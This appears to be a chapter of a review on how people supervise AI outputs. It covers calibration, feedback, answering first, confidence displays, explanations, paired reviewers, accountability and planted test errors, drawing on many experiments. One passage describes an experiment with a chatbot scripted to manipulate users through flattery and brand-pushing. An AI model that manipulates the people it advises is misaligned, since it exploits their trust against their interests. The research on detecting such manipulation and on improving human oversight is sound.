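In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced", two years after Lichtenstein had published her own training experiments. A supervisor's more accurate confidence estimate doesn't by itself correct any of the AI's errors. As an earlier example showed, a reviewer can be almost perfectly calibrated about her approvals and still miss 40% of those errors.

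Suppose another reviewer has approved 1,000 outputs, 67 of them wrong. She is somewhat overconfident, and training teaches her to state the right numbers.

| Her confidence before training | Her confidence after training | Approvals | Missed errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 600 | 12 |
| 95% | 90% | 300 | 30 |
| 85% | 75% | 100 | 25 |

If she does nothing with her doubts, she misses 67 errors both before and after the training. If she always rechecks the 100 approvals she is least sure of, the training still makes no difference. It lowered her confidence ratings without changing their order, so she rechecks the same 100 outputs, which contain 25 errors.

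The training helps only if the supervisor rechecks every approval in which her confidence is below a fixed level, say 92%. Before the training, she would recheck 100 approvals containing 25 errors. Afterwards she would recheck 400 containing 55, so she could catch up to 30 more errors by doing 300 more rechecks. Better resolution would let her catch more errors with fewer rechecks, since it would put more of the 67 errors among the 100 approvals she doubts most.

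People can check a diagnosis and still miss that it is wrong. In the life-support experiment, a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had called up every reading they needed to disprove it. They may not have understood the readings, or they may have explained the contradiction away. Telling such people to be less confident would make them look again, but they would also need to learn what a bad reading looks like.

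Feedback can also change what people do without improving their calibration. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people practised fractions with an AI assistant that gave complete answers only on request. After each problem, some received a short message describing how much of the work they had handed to the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The messages roughly halved the odds of their asking for a complete answer. Those who got the messages also did better in a later test without AI, although the margin of error for that gain just includes zero. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how well they judged themselves.

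The researchers didn't measure whether anyone caught the AI's errors, but an employer could try the same idea on supervisors. A reviewer might see a message such as "You opened the source document for 3 of your last 40 approvals." This would draw her attention to how often she checks, without relying on a change in her confidence to make her check more.

### What feedback does the job supply?

A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, whatever the forecast was, but most supervisors learn about only some of their mistakes, often much later.

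| Job | What the supervisor may find out | What often stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approving prescriptions | Side effects that patients report | Wrong treatments that patients quietly stop using |
| Watching a self-steering car | Mistakes that force the driver to brake or swerve | Misjudgments that happened to cause no harm |
| Rating answers for AI training | Whether other raters agreed, if anyone says so | Whether the preferred answer was true |
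| Reviewing an agent's code | Failed tests and bug reports | Defects that nobody has triggered yet |

Such patchy feedback can make a supervisor overconfident. The reviewer in the earlier example caught 30 of the AI's 50 errors. If only one in ten of the 20 she missed is ever discovered, she hears about two. As far as she can tell, she caught 30 of 32 errors, a detection rate of 94%, but her real rate is 60%. She could keep careful records, compare her confidence with them every month, and become steadily surer of a figure that is far too high. She may also never learn about her false corrections, because nobody sees what would have happened if she had left the output alone.

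An employer can give a supervisor better feedback by having experts recheck a random sample of her approvals. This is slow, since about 2% of them are wrong and a sample of 100 would turn up only about two missed errors. Planted errors would give her more to learn from, because the employer already knows where they are.

The employer should also choose carefully which score it reports. The colleague in the earlier example who approved all 1,000 outputs unread, 95% sure of each, would get an excellent Brier score of about 0.05 while catching no errors. Even accurate feedback on every case could make a careful reviewer miss more errors if it mainly taught her how rare they are, as happened in the search experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed. Feedback for supervisors should therefore include the share of errors they caught and the number of correct outputs they changed, as well as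 how often they were right overall.

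## Which checking procedures help a single reviewer?

An employer can also change how reviewers check each output, without training them or changing how confident they are. No procedure helps everywhere. One option is to ask reviewers to answer before they see the AI's answer. A group of procedures that included this one helped in an early experiment with members of the public, but asking for an answer first gave no clear benefit in two recent trials with doctors. Showing the AI's confidence helps when that confidence is accurate, and explanations help when checking them is easier than doing the task. None of the main experiments reports how good people thought they were at spotting the AI's errors, so where a procedure worked, we don't know whether it did so by reducing overconfidence in checking.

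### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing procedures make the reviewer think before accepting the AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists, pause before a diagnosis, or have to name an alternative before accepting it. In theory, people seldom weigh each of an AI's recommendations and instead follow the AI or not based on a general view of how good it is, so something has to interrupt that habit.

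In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such procedures on 199 people recruited online. For each photo of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, such as a pile of rice, and suggested replacing something else.

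Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise their answer, others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
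| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing procedures more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected. But people working without AI answered nearly twice as many of those cases correctly as people using the procedures, so the procedures undid only part of the harm from the AI's wrong suggestions.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, people with a forcing procedure were right on about 67% of the questions the AI got right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss cancelled most of the gain from catching its errors. A forcing procedure is therefore most useful where a missed error does much more harm than a false correction.

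The three procedures didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works best. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong suggestions. People did best on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted least, so if an employer lets reviewers choose their own software, they may pick the version with which they catch the fewest errors.

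### A heart-sound AI that stops working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested having people answer before they saw the verdict of an AI that gradually broke down. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Everyone judged whether 40 recorded heart sounds were normal or abnormal. Half, chosen at random, saw the AI's verdict before they heard each recording. The other half listened, gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their own.

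The researchers told both groups that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but they had edited its verdicts so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so participants' accuracy there is the share of AI errors they caught, which was 65% for people who saw the AI's verdict first and 52% for people who answered first.

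Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They report that accuracy changed differently in the two groups over the four blocks (p = .037), but don't test the last block separately. The published averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.09 for the gap in that block, so it could be due to chance. Across all four blocks, the groups were about equally accurate. The trial is fairly good evidence that answering first didn't help here, and weak evidence that it did harm.

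In the first block, the AI working alone was right 90% of the time, nine percentage points more often than the people supervising it. By the formula given earlier, their false corrections must have outnumbered the errors they caught by about nine per 100 cases.

### Why answering first failed

In the last three blocks, people who answered first were more accurate before they saw the AI's verdicts than afterwards. Answering first produced independent opinions, but people often gave up correct ones because they didn't trust them enough.

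Overconfidence doesn't seem to have been the problem. In the answer-first group, confidence in the first answers fell over the four blocks, even though those answers didn't become less accurate. Trust in the AI also fell, but more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to blame themselves for the disagreements.

If they believed that figure, giving way was reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone and thinks the AI is right 96% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the odds that the AI is right when they disagree are

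(0.96 × 0.25) to (0.75 × 0.04), or 8 to 1.

A run of disagreements should make her suspect the AI, though a single one gives her little reason to. In ten cases, she should expect to disagree about 2.7 times with an AI that is 96% accurate and 7.5 times with one that is always wrong. Answering first produces the record needed to notice the difference, but somebody has to count the disagreements, and nobody asked these participants to. A hospital could have its software track how often doctors' first answers differ from the AI's and raise an alarm when the rate jumps, though that idea still needs testing.

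The trial has other limits. The AI's reliability fell in the same order for every participant, within 40 cases, so it's hard to separate the effect of this decline from the effects of tiredness or the mismatched pictures. The participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. Real AI systems rarely go wrong every time, and a milder fault might be easier to miss.

### Other tests of answering first

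In a second trial, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*) gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs and criticised both. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% using ordinary resources without AI. The difference between the two orders wasn't significant overall, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient.

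This AI was usually right, so the trial mostly tested how well physicians used good advice. Answering before seeing the advice should look worse in such a test, because it encourages people to keep their own opinions. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists likewise agreed with an AI most when they saw its findings at the start. The AI was better than they were, but following it improved their diagnoses only slightly because they also followed its mistakes.

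In the study by Everett and colleagues, the physician's answer also appeared to influence the AI's. When the physician answered first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A reviewer will feel reassured when an AI agrees with her, but the agreement is little evidence that she is right if the AI has read her answer. An employer who wants two independent opinions has to keep the reviewer and the AI from seeing each other's answers.

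Answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't alert the reviewer when both make the same mistake, even if their opinions are independent. These shared mistakes accounted for most missed errors in six of the seven clinical data sets described earlier.

Answering first takes only modest extra time, at least for long cases. In Everett and colleagues' study, it added about a minute to the ten and a half minutes physicians spent on each case, or about a minute and a half among those who followed the instructions. But for a reviewer who approves hundreds of short outputs a day, forming an opinion on each one first could easily double the work.

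*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review that appeared before the heart-sound trial, lists cognitive forcing among the methods that help people choose when to rely on an AI. The positive and negative results may both be right. Buçinca and colleagues' participants could see the rice in the photo, so they could catch the AI's mistake with a moment's thought. A heart murmur is harder to be sure of, and the doctors in the trial had heard that the AI almost never missed one.

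### Showing the AI's confidence

If the AI displays how sure it is, the reviewer can focus on the outputs most likely to be wrong. In an experiment reported in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI's advice. Well-calibrated confidence scores improved their accuracy by 20%, while miscalibrated scores improved it by only 2%, which could be due to chance. People tended to accept wrong advice when the AI was highly confident and to reject correct advice when it was not.

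The display therefore makes the check depend on the AI's judgment instead of the reviewer's. Most people can't tell when an AI's confidence is wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence* (2024), only 26% of participants with an overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. Participants in that group wrongly relied on the AI 41% of the time, compared with 28% for those with a well-calibrated AI. In Li and Steyvers's training experiment, people learned to discount an AI's confidence, but they found out after every case whether the AI had been right.

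Showing confidence scores can make a reviewer miss more errors, even if the AI is less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and marks 200 outputs as uncertain. Without the scores, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors in both the uncertain outputs and the rest. With them, she reads the uncertain outputs more closely and catches 80% of their errors, but she skims the rest and catches only 30%. She then catches fewer errors overall if fewer than 30 of the 50 are in the uncertain outputs.

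| Errors among the 200 uncertain outputs | Errors among the 800 confident outputs | Caught without the scores | Caught with the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 30 | 35 |
| 20 | 30 | 30 | 25 |

In the second row, an uncertain output is still more than twice as likely to be wrong as a confident one, yet the reviewer would do better without the scores. With these figures, showing the scores helps only if more than 30 of the 50 errors are among the uncertain outputs. An employer can find out whether the scores would help by checking what share of the AI's known errors are among its uncertain outputs.

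The reviewer also has to be able to do something about an uncertain output. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but didn't improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. Sending such cases to a specialist, or giving the reviewer evidence that the AI didn't have, would make more sense.

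Expressing doubt in words seems to work less well. The same paper reports that hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice in general, without making them more accurate. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three methods on 400 people: a permanent reminder that the AI can be wrong, highlighting of the words the AI was unsure of, and advice that only implied an answer. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that each method reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but that they generally didn't help people tell when to rely on the AI. Participants in some groups became more confident after relying on it badly.

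Explaining the AI's uncertainty doesn't seem to make people more cautious either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7 both with such an explanation and without any explanation.

### Explanations

An AI's explanation can help a reviewer by exposing faulty reasoning, but it can also just sound convincing. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues had students solve difficult visual puzzles, choosing the shape that completes a pattern, with help from an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. Students who read the AI's written explanation corrected 16.2% of its errors, while those who instead saw the probability it gave to each possible answer corrected 37.5%.

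The paper's first version was titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). In August 2026 the researchers gave it a more neutral title and reported that the differences in error correction among the four kinds of AI support were not significant (p = .055). Each group had only 20 people, and each person saw four AI errors, so the two percentages represent 13 and 30 corrections out of 80.

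Another reason for caution is that the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a different model built for these puzzles, so the two groups may not have seen the same wrong answers. The probabilities also showed which answer the AI ranked second, which may have helped students correct its mistakes as well as notice them. That matters because the study counted an error as corrected only if the student found the right answer, and students without AI solved only about a quarter of the puzzles.

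With logic problems from the law school admission test, the order reversed.

| | Puzzles: AI errors corrected | Puzzles: right AI answers accepted | Logic: AI errors corrected | Logic: right AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's written explanation | 16.2% | 84.2% | 47.5% | 89.2% |
| Probability of each answer | 37.5% | 75.8% | 35.0% | 55.0% |

On the logic problems, the groups differed significantly. People who read the AI's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 55.5% for people who read explanations written by experts. But those who read the AI's explanations still missed more than half of its errors. The probabilities were less useful here, partly because the AI often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

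Cohen and colleagues suggest that the format matters, because a reader can compare a written explanation of an argument with the argument, but has to translate a written explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes. The researchers can't be sure, because the two experiments also used different AI models.

A smaller experiment with 27 students separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Students solved 37% of the visual puzzles alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer, while their confidence in their answers barely changed. When they then saw the explanation, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 49%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. An explanation that readers can't check may therefore make them more confident without making them more accurate.

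### When can a reviewer check an explanation?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether checking is worth the effort. If reading the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many will just accept the AI's answer. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but made no difference in easy ones. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers made the explanations easier to understand or paid more for right answers.

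One can put the reviewer's choice as a rough calculation. Checking is worth the effort if

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × harm of a missed error > cost of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check reveals 80% of its errors, and a missed error costs $50. A check is then worth up to $2. That doesn't justify ten minutes of a professional's time, but it may justify one minute, if a good explanation makes the check that fast. But the reviewer acts on her own estimates of these numbers. If she overtrusts the AI and thinks it is wrong only 1% of the time, a check seems worth just 40 cents. She also may not count the harm in full if it falls on a patient or a customer.

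Sources can make checking faster. A lawyer can verify a quotation in a minute if the AI links to the page of the judgment it comes from, whereas finding the page herself might take an hour. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers. Explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. According to the paper, sources presumably won't help if they are unreliable or the links are broken, and a reviewer has to open them to find out.

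A checkable explanation isn't always enough. In the meal experiment, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photo could see that the rice was missing. People who saw the list immediately still found the main source of carbohydrates in only 8% of these cases. Vasconcelos and colleagues would say that comparing the list with the photo took about as much effort as judging the meal without the AI. Making people look at the evidence before the AI's answer probably helps most with mistakes like this one, which are easy to see once somebody looks.

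### Checklists and considering the opposite

Checklists should help with errors of omission. In the earlier example of a payment form that doesn't handle declined cards, the entry "What happens if the payment fails?" would prompt the code reviewer to look for the missing step. But a checklist covers only problems that somebody thought of in advance, and reviewers can tick the boxes without doing the checks.

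Considering the opposite means that, before accepting an answer, the reviewer gives a reason it might be wrong or rules out an alternative. This could help even when the reviewer and the AI have made the same mistake, because it doesn't depend on them disagreeing.

The evidence for both is indirect. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which procedures used at the moment of decision, a group that includes checklists, improved diagnoses more than general teaching about bias did. In one of the calibration experiments described earlier, people working without AI became better calibrated when they explained why their own answers might be wrong. Neither finding shows that reviewers would catch more of an AI's errors.

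Two experiments suggest that making people reflect can fail or backfire. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or pushing a particular brand. People who got no warnings went along with 71.7% of its suggestions. That fell to 53.7% in a group where a second AI flagged manipulative messages as they appeared. A third group also had to write a reply to each warning, and did no better than people who got no warnings. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. *AI Watchdog* suggests, but did not test, that writing replies took up attention people needed for the chatbot's message.

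The warnings that worked were about a particular message, whereas general warnings gave Vicente and Matute mixed results. Warning about a particular message requires a second system that can recognise the problem, and in this experiment that system agreed with the script only about 80% of the time.

In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on managing diabetes, questions from the AI prompted people to think harder but may have made their decisions worse. Thinking harder may have led them to doubt good advice as well as bad.

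### Choosing a procedure

| Procedure | Where it is most likely to help | Where it probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | The reviewer can judge the case well alone and has reason to stand by her answer | She believes the AI is almost never wrong, or makes the same mistakes as the AI |
| Showing the AI's confidence | Most of the AI's errors are among its uncertain outputs | The AI is often sure of its wrong answers, or the reviewer can't resolve uncertain cases |
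| Explanations and sources | Checking them against the evidence is much quicker than doing the task | The reviewer would have to redo the task to check them |
| Checklists (little direct evidence) | The AI tends to leave out the same kinds of thing | The errors are new or varied |
| Considering the opposite (little direct evidence) | The reviewer knows enough to think of a realistic alternative | She has little time, or the AI is usually right and false corrections do a lot of harm |

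The job also limits which procedures a reviewer can use. A doctor approving acne prescriptions can decide on a treatment before she opens the AI's suggestion. Someone supervising a self-steering car has no time to write down what she would do at each junction. A code reviewer who wrote the whole program first wouldn't need the AI agent, but before reading its code she could spend five minutes listing what the program must do and which unusual cases it must handle, and then test each one.

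## Do second reviewers, accountability and planted errors help a team?

A second reviewer usually helps less than an employer might hope, because two people overlook many of the same errors and each may check less when someone else is also checking. In one pair of experiments, people stopped slacking when they expected feedback on their own results. Planted errors, known mistakes that an employer adds to the work, can supply that feedback, but there is little direct evidence yet that they make people better at supervising AI. Most researchers in this area measured how much people checked, and few asked people how good they thought they were at checking.

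### Two reviewers

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of the AI's errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. The share of errors that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The correlation is 0 if the two reviewers miss errors independently, and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. It will usually be above 0, because some errors are hard for anyone to spot and colleagues have often had the same training.

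| Share each reviewer misses | Correlation | Share both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 16% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 28% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 37.5% |

In the last row, each reviewer checks a little less carefully because the other is there. Together they miss 37.5% of the errors, only slightly fewer than the 40% one careful reviewer would miss alone.

Overconfident reviewers will greatly overestimate how many errors they can catch in pairs. If both think they catch 90% of errors and assume that their misses are unrelated, they will expect only 1% to get past both of them. In the second row of the table, the real figure is 28%.

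A second reviewer can also add mistaken objections. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 4% of the AI's correct outputs and either can block an output, together they could block up to 8% of the correct outputs. A third person who settles disagreements can reduce these mistakes but may also overrule a correct objection.

### Do people check less in pairs?

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. An experiment in Skitka's NASA report compared 48 two-person crews with 48 people working alone on the simulated flights described earlier. In the crews, the pilot followed the moving target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while doing multiplication problems. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

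On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did no better than people working alone. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) reports the same finding. If two people had each missed 31% independently, together they would have missed only about 10%. But the researchers didn't measure how much each person monitored, so the co-pilots may have been loafing or busy with their multiplication. *Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier et al., 2001) also reports no obvious benefit from crews.

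In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey directly measured how people checked an automated system. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant in which the system made 144 diagnoses. Participants could verify each diagnosis by opening two readings, but they also had two other tasks to do. Half worked alone. The other half believed that a partner at the next desk was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

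People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average. Members of pairs each checked 85, and together they covered 125. The difference between 125 and 112 was not significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person. The averages suggest that it removed only about half of the potential benefit, though with 36 people this estimate is rough. Solo participants left 32 diagnoses unchecked and pairs left 19, while two people checking independently at the solo rate would have left about seven.

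Members of pairs checked a quarter less than people working alone, but they didn't rate their own performance significantly lower. If larger studies confirm this, working in pairs could make people overconfident in their checking. However, the ratings used only a four-point scale. The automated system never made a mistake, so the experiment couldn't measure how many errors people would have missed.

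*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation failed. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. When members of pairs expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs had an advantage over one person.

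Whether a 25% drop in each person's catch rate cancels the benefit of a second reviewer depends on how good people are alone. If one person alone catches 60% of failures, two who each catch 45% would together catch about 70% if their misses are unrelated. Under the same assumption, the pair would do worse than one person only if that person alone catches more than about 89%. Loafing should therefore matter most where individual reviewers are already very good, or where the two tend to miss the same errors.

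People may also loaf when their partner is a machine. In a 2023 experiment reported by Gizmodo, people inspecting circuit boards spotted fewer defects if they believed a competent robot had already checked the boards. Programmers could likewise miss more bugs when they review code that an AI reviewer has already approved.

### Two readers for each mammogram

Double reading of mammograms shows that a second person can help. Two radiologists usually read each mammogram, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, although American clinics often use only one. In 2008 Paul Taylor and Henry Potts combined studies of double reading in which a further step settled disagreements between the two readers. They estimated that this kind of double reading found 2% to 15% more cancers than single reading and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.

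The gain is worthwhile, but much smaller than it would be if the two readers' misses were unrelated. If one reader catches 70% of cancers, finding 8% more would bring the total to about 76%, compared with 91% for two independent readers. The gap implies a correlation of about 0.7 between the readers' misses, though part of the gap may come from cancers that one reader spotted but the other persuaded the team to dismiss.

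Double reading probably discourages loafing more than the laboratory tasks did. Each radiologist records a verdict on every image, so a lazy reader can't leave the work to a colleague unnoticed. Reading images is also the radiologist's main task, while the students in the simulated plant had two other jobs to do at the same time.

### Accountability

Individual feedback works partly because it makes people accountable for their own checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability on its own in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants supervised an automated aid on simulated flights. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Holding reviewers accountable only for how many outputs they clear is unlikely to bring the same benefit.

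Professional pilots responded differently in an earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reported in *Automation Bias*. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Making pilots accountable may add little because they already feel responsible for their passengers. Or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, in which case the feeling needn't have caused the extra checking.

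In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz studied accountability in office work through six experiments with 1,370 people, including 160 retail workers. In the first, participants checked four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. One wrongly listed the shop as open around the clock, and another advertised free shipping on all orders instead of only those over $50. The researchers told one group to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, and told the other that a basic check was enough and no manager would look.

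People who felt less accountable scored higher on a complacency questionnaire, and those with higher scores accepted more of the wrong posts. The researchers conclude that a lack of accountability makes employees complacent and leads them to accept errors.

The experiments support this less firmly than you might expect from how many there are. In their main analyses, Le and Kunz used people's ratings of how accountable they felt, not their randomly assigned groups. Conscientious people might feel more accountable and also be less complacent, whatever their instructions. Feeling less accountable also had no significant direct effect on accepting wrong posts. If you add the direct and indirect estimates for the first experiment, each one-point drop in felt accountability raised the odds of accepting the wrong opening hours by roughly 20% but lowered the odds of accepting the wrong shipping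 offer by about 13%.

On the research website SERVSIG, the researchers write that the "primary driver of AI complacency is not overconfidence in AI". They measured over-reliance on AI, and in one experiment it had no clear link with accountability. Both the claim and the measure concern trust in the AI. The researchers didn't ask people how good they thought they were at catching its errors, so the experiments wouldn't have detected someone who skipped a thorough check because she overrated her ability to spot mistakes at a glance.

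Reviewers can be held accountable for their results or for following procedure. More complacent participants were more inclined than others to follow wrong AI output when they were to be judged on procedure, but not when they were to be judged on results. In earlier research by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates, however, people who had to answer for their procedure made better judgments. An employer could combine the two by judging reviewers on errors caught, false corrections and whether they opened the evidence. Including false corrections matters because someone judged only on missed errors has an incentive to object to anything doubtful.

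### Why vigilance gets more expensive

An employer might instead pay people to be careful. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves. They call it the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine.

A simplified version of their argument starts with an employer who can see whether an output turned out right, but not whether anyone checked it. It pays the reviewer a bonus for each right result. Her checking affects the result only when the AI was wrong, so checking is worth her while only if

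bonus × AI's error rate × share of errors she would catch ≥ cost of checking

Suppose a check takes $1 worth of the reviewer's effort and would catch 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the bonus for a correct output has to be at least $25 to make checking worthwhile for her. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $250. Almost every output is correct whether or not she checks it, so the employer would pay $250 nearly every time for $1 worth of checking.

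In this model, the reviewer neglects her work even though she knows exactly how good she is at it. Overconfidence would make the problem worse. Suppose a glance catches 40% of errors and a careful check catches 80%, but she thinks a glance catches 75%. She believes a careful check would raise her catch rate by five percentage points when it would actually raise it by 40, so the bonus would have to be eight times as large to persuade her to check carefully.

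Bastani and Cachon conclude that some companies may sensibly delay adopting AI, let it work unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. An AI with predictable weaknesses is cheaper to supervise, because people can focus on the tasks it tends to fail at. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes related work by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, and warns that giving an AI too much authority can reduce people's motivation. These economic arguments leave out professional pride and the fear of harming somebody, which may keep many people checking for much less pay than the model predicts.

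### How planted errors work

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. A message tells screeners when they have caught or missed one of these fictional items. An employer could similarly insert mistakes into an AI's output and tell reviewers of contracts or code which ones they caught or missed.

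The employer gains a measure of the detection rate, which ordinary records can't supply. It can also estimate how many real errors remain:

real errors in total ≈ real errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught

A reviewer who catches 60% of the planted errors and 30 real ones has probably faced about 50 real errors and missed about 20. This estimate is sound only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Judging one reviewer also takes many planted errors. With 20, a reviewer whose true detection rate is 60% could easily score anywhere from 40% to 80%. With 100, the likely range is about 50% to 70%.

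The employer could also measure overconfidence by asking reviewers what share of the planted errors they think they caught. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, suggests that companies ask reviewers for confidence scores before and after they verify the AI's work, and look for high confidence with low accuracy. This method could miss overconfident reviewers when the AI is usually right, because their confidence would be justified for most of the work they approve.

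Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should make reviewers more willing to object. The reviewer in the earlier example, whose threshold suited a 1% error rate, missed 51 of the 100 errors in 10,000 outputs and made 12 false corrections. If her employer adds about 420 outputs with planted errors, 5% of the outputs she reads will be wrong. With a threshold suited to that rate, she would miss 30 of the real errors instead of 51, but make 65 false corrections instead of 12. She would also spend time reviewing the planted outputs.

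Planted errors can also reduce what an employer has to pay for vigilance, because the employer knows which outputs contain them. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and a careful reviewer catches 80% of those, a bonus of $25 per catch would pay her about $1 per output on average, enough to cover $1 of effort on each. The employer would need to deduct something for false corrections, because otherwise she could collect the bonuses by rejecting everything.

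### What can go wrong

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors. If the employer makes them by changing numbers in finished reports, reviewers may get good at spotting changed numbers but no better at noticing a missing section. Their scores would rise even though they caught no more real errors, which could make them and their managers overconfident. The employer should base planted errors on mistakes the AI has actually made, including omissions, and keep changing them.

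An employer also has to prevent planted errors from doing harm. A fictional gun disappears from the screen, but a wrong dose planted in a prescription could reach a patient if the reviewer approves it and the software doesn't remove it. Reviewers who know about the tests may mistake a real error for a planted one and treat it less seriously. If nobody tells them how often the AI itself is wrong, they may blame it for the planted errors and start rejecting good work.

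How the employer reports the results also matters. Coney recommends sharing them anonymously with the whole team, which would spare people embarrassment. But in the experiments on shared monitoring, people made a full effort when they expected feedback on their own performance. A private report for each reviewer would also avoid embarrassment and would probably work better. These are inferences from airports and laboratories, since American Banker offers advice without testing it. Researchers still need to test whether planted errors reduce the number of real AI errors that people miss.

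### Whose judgment should count?

When two reviewers disagree, someone has to decide whom to believe. Bahrami and colleagues studied this in *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010). Two people each judged which of two brief displays contained a slightly brighter pattern, and when they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. Pairs who were similarly good at the task did better than their better member did alone, but when their abilities were very different, the pair did worse than its better member.

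The researchers explained this by assuming that people tell each other how confident they are and go with whoever is more confident. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two people's sensitivities, their joint sensitivity is then

(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2

A pair's joint sensitivity exceeds the better person's only if the weaker person's is at least about 41% as high as the better person's. Below that, the pair too often accepts the weaker person's answer when that person is confident but wrong.

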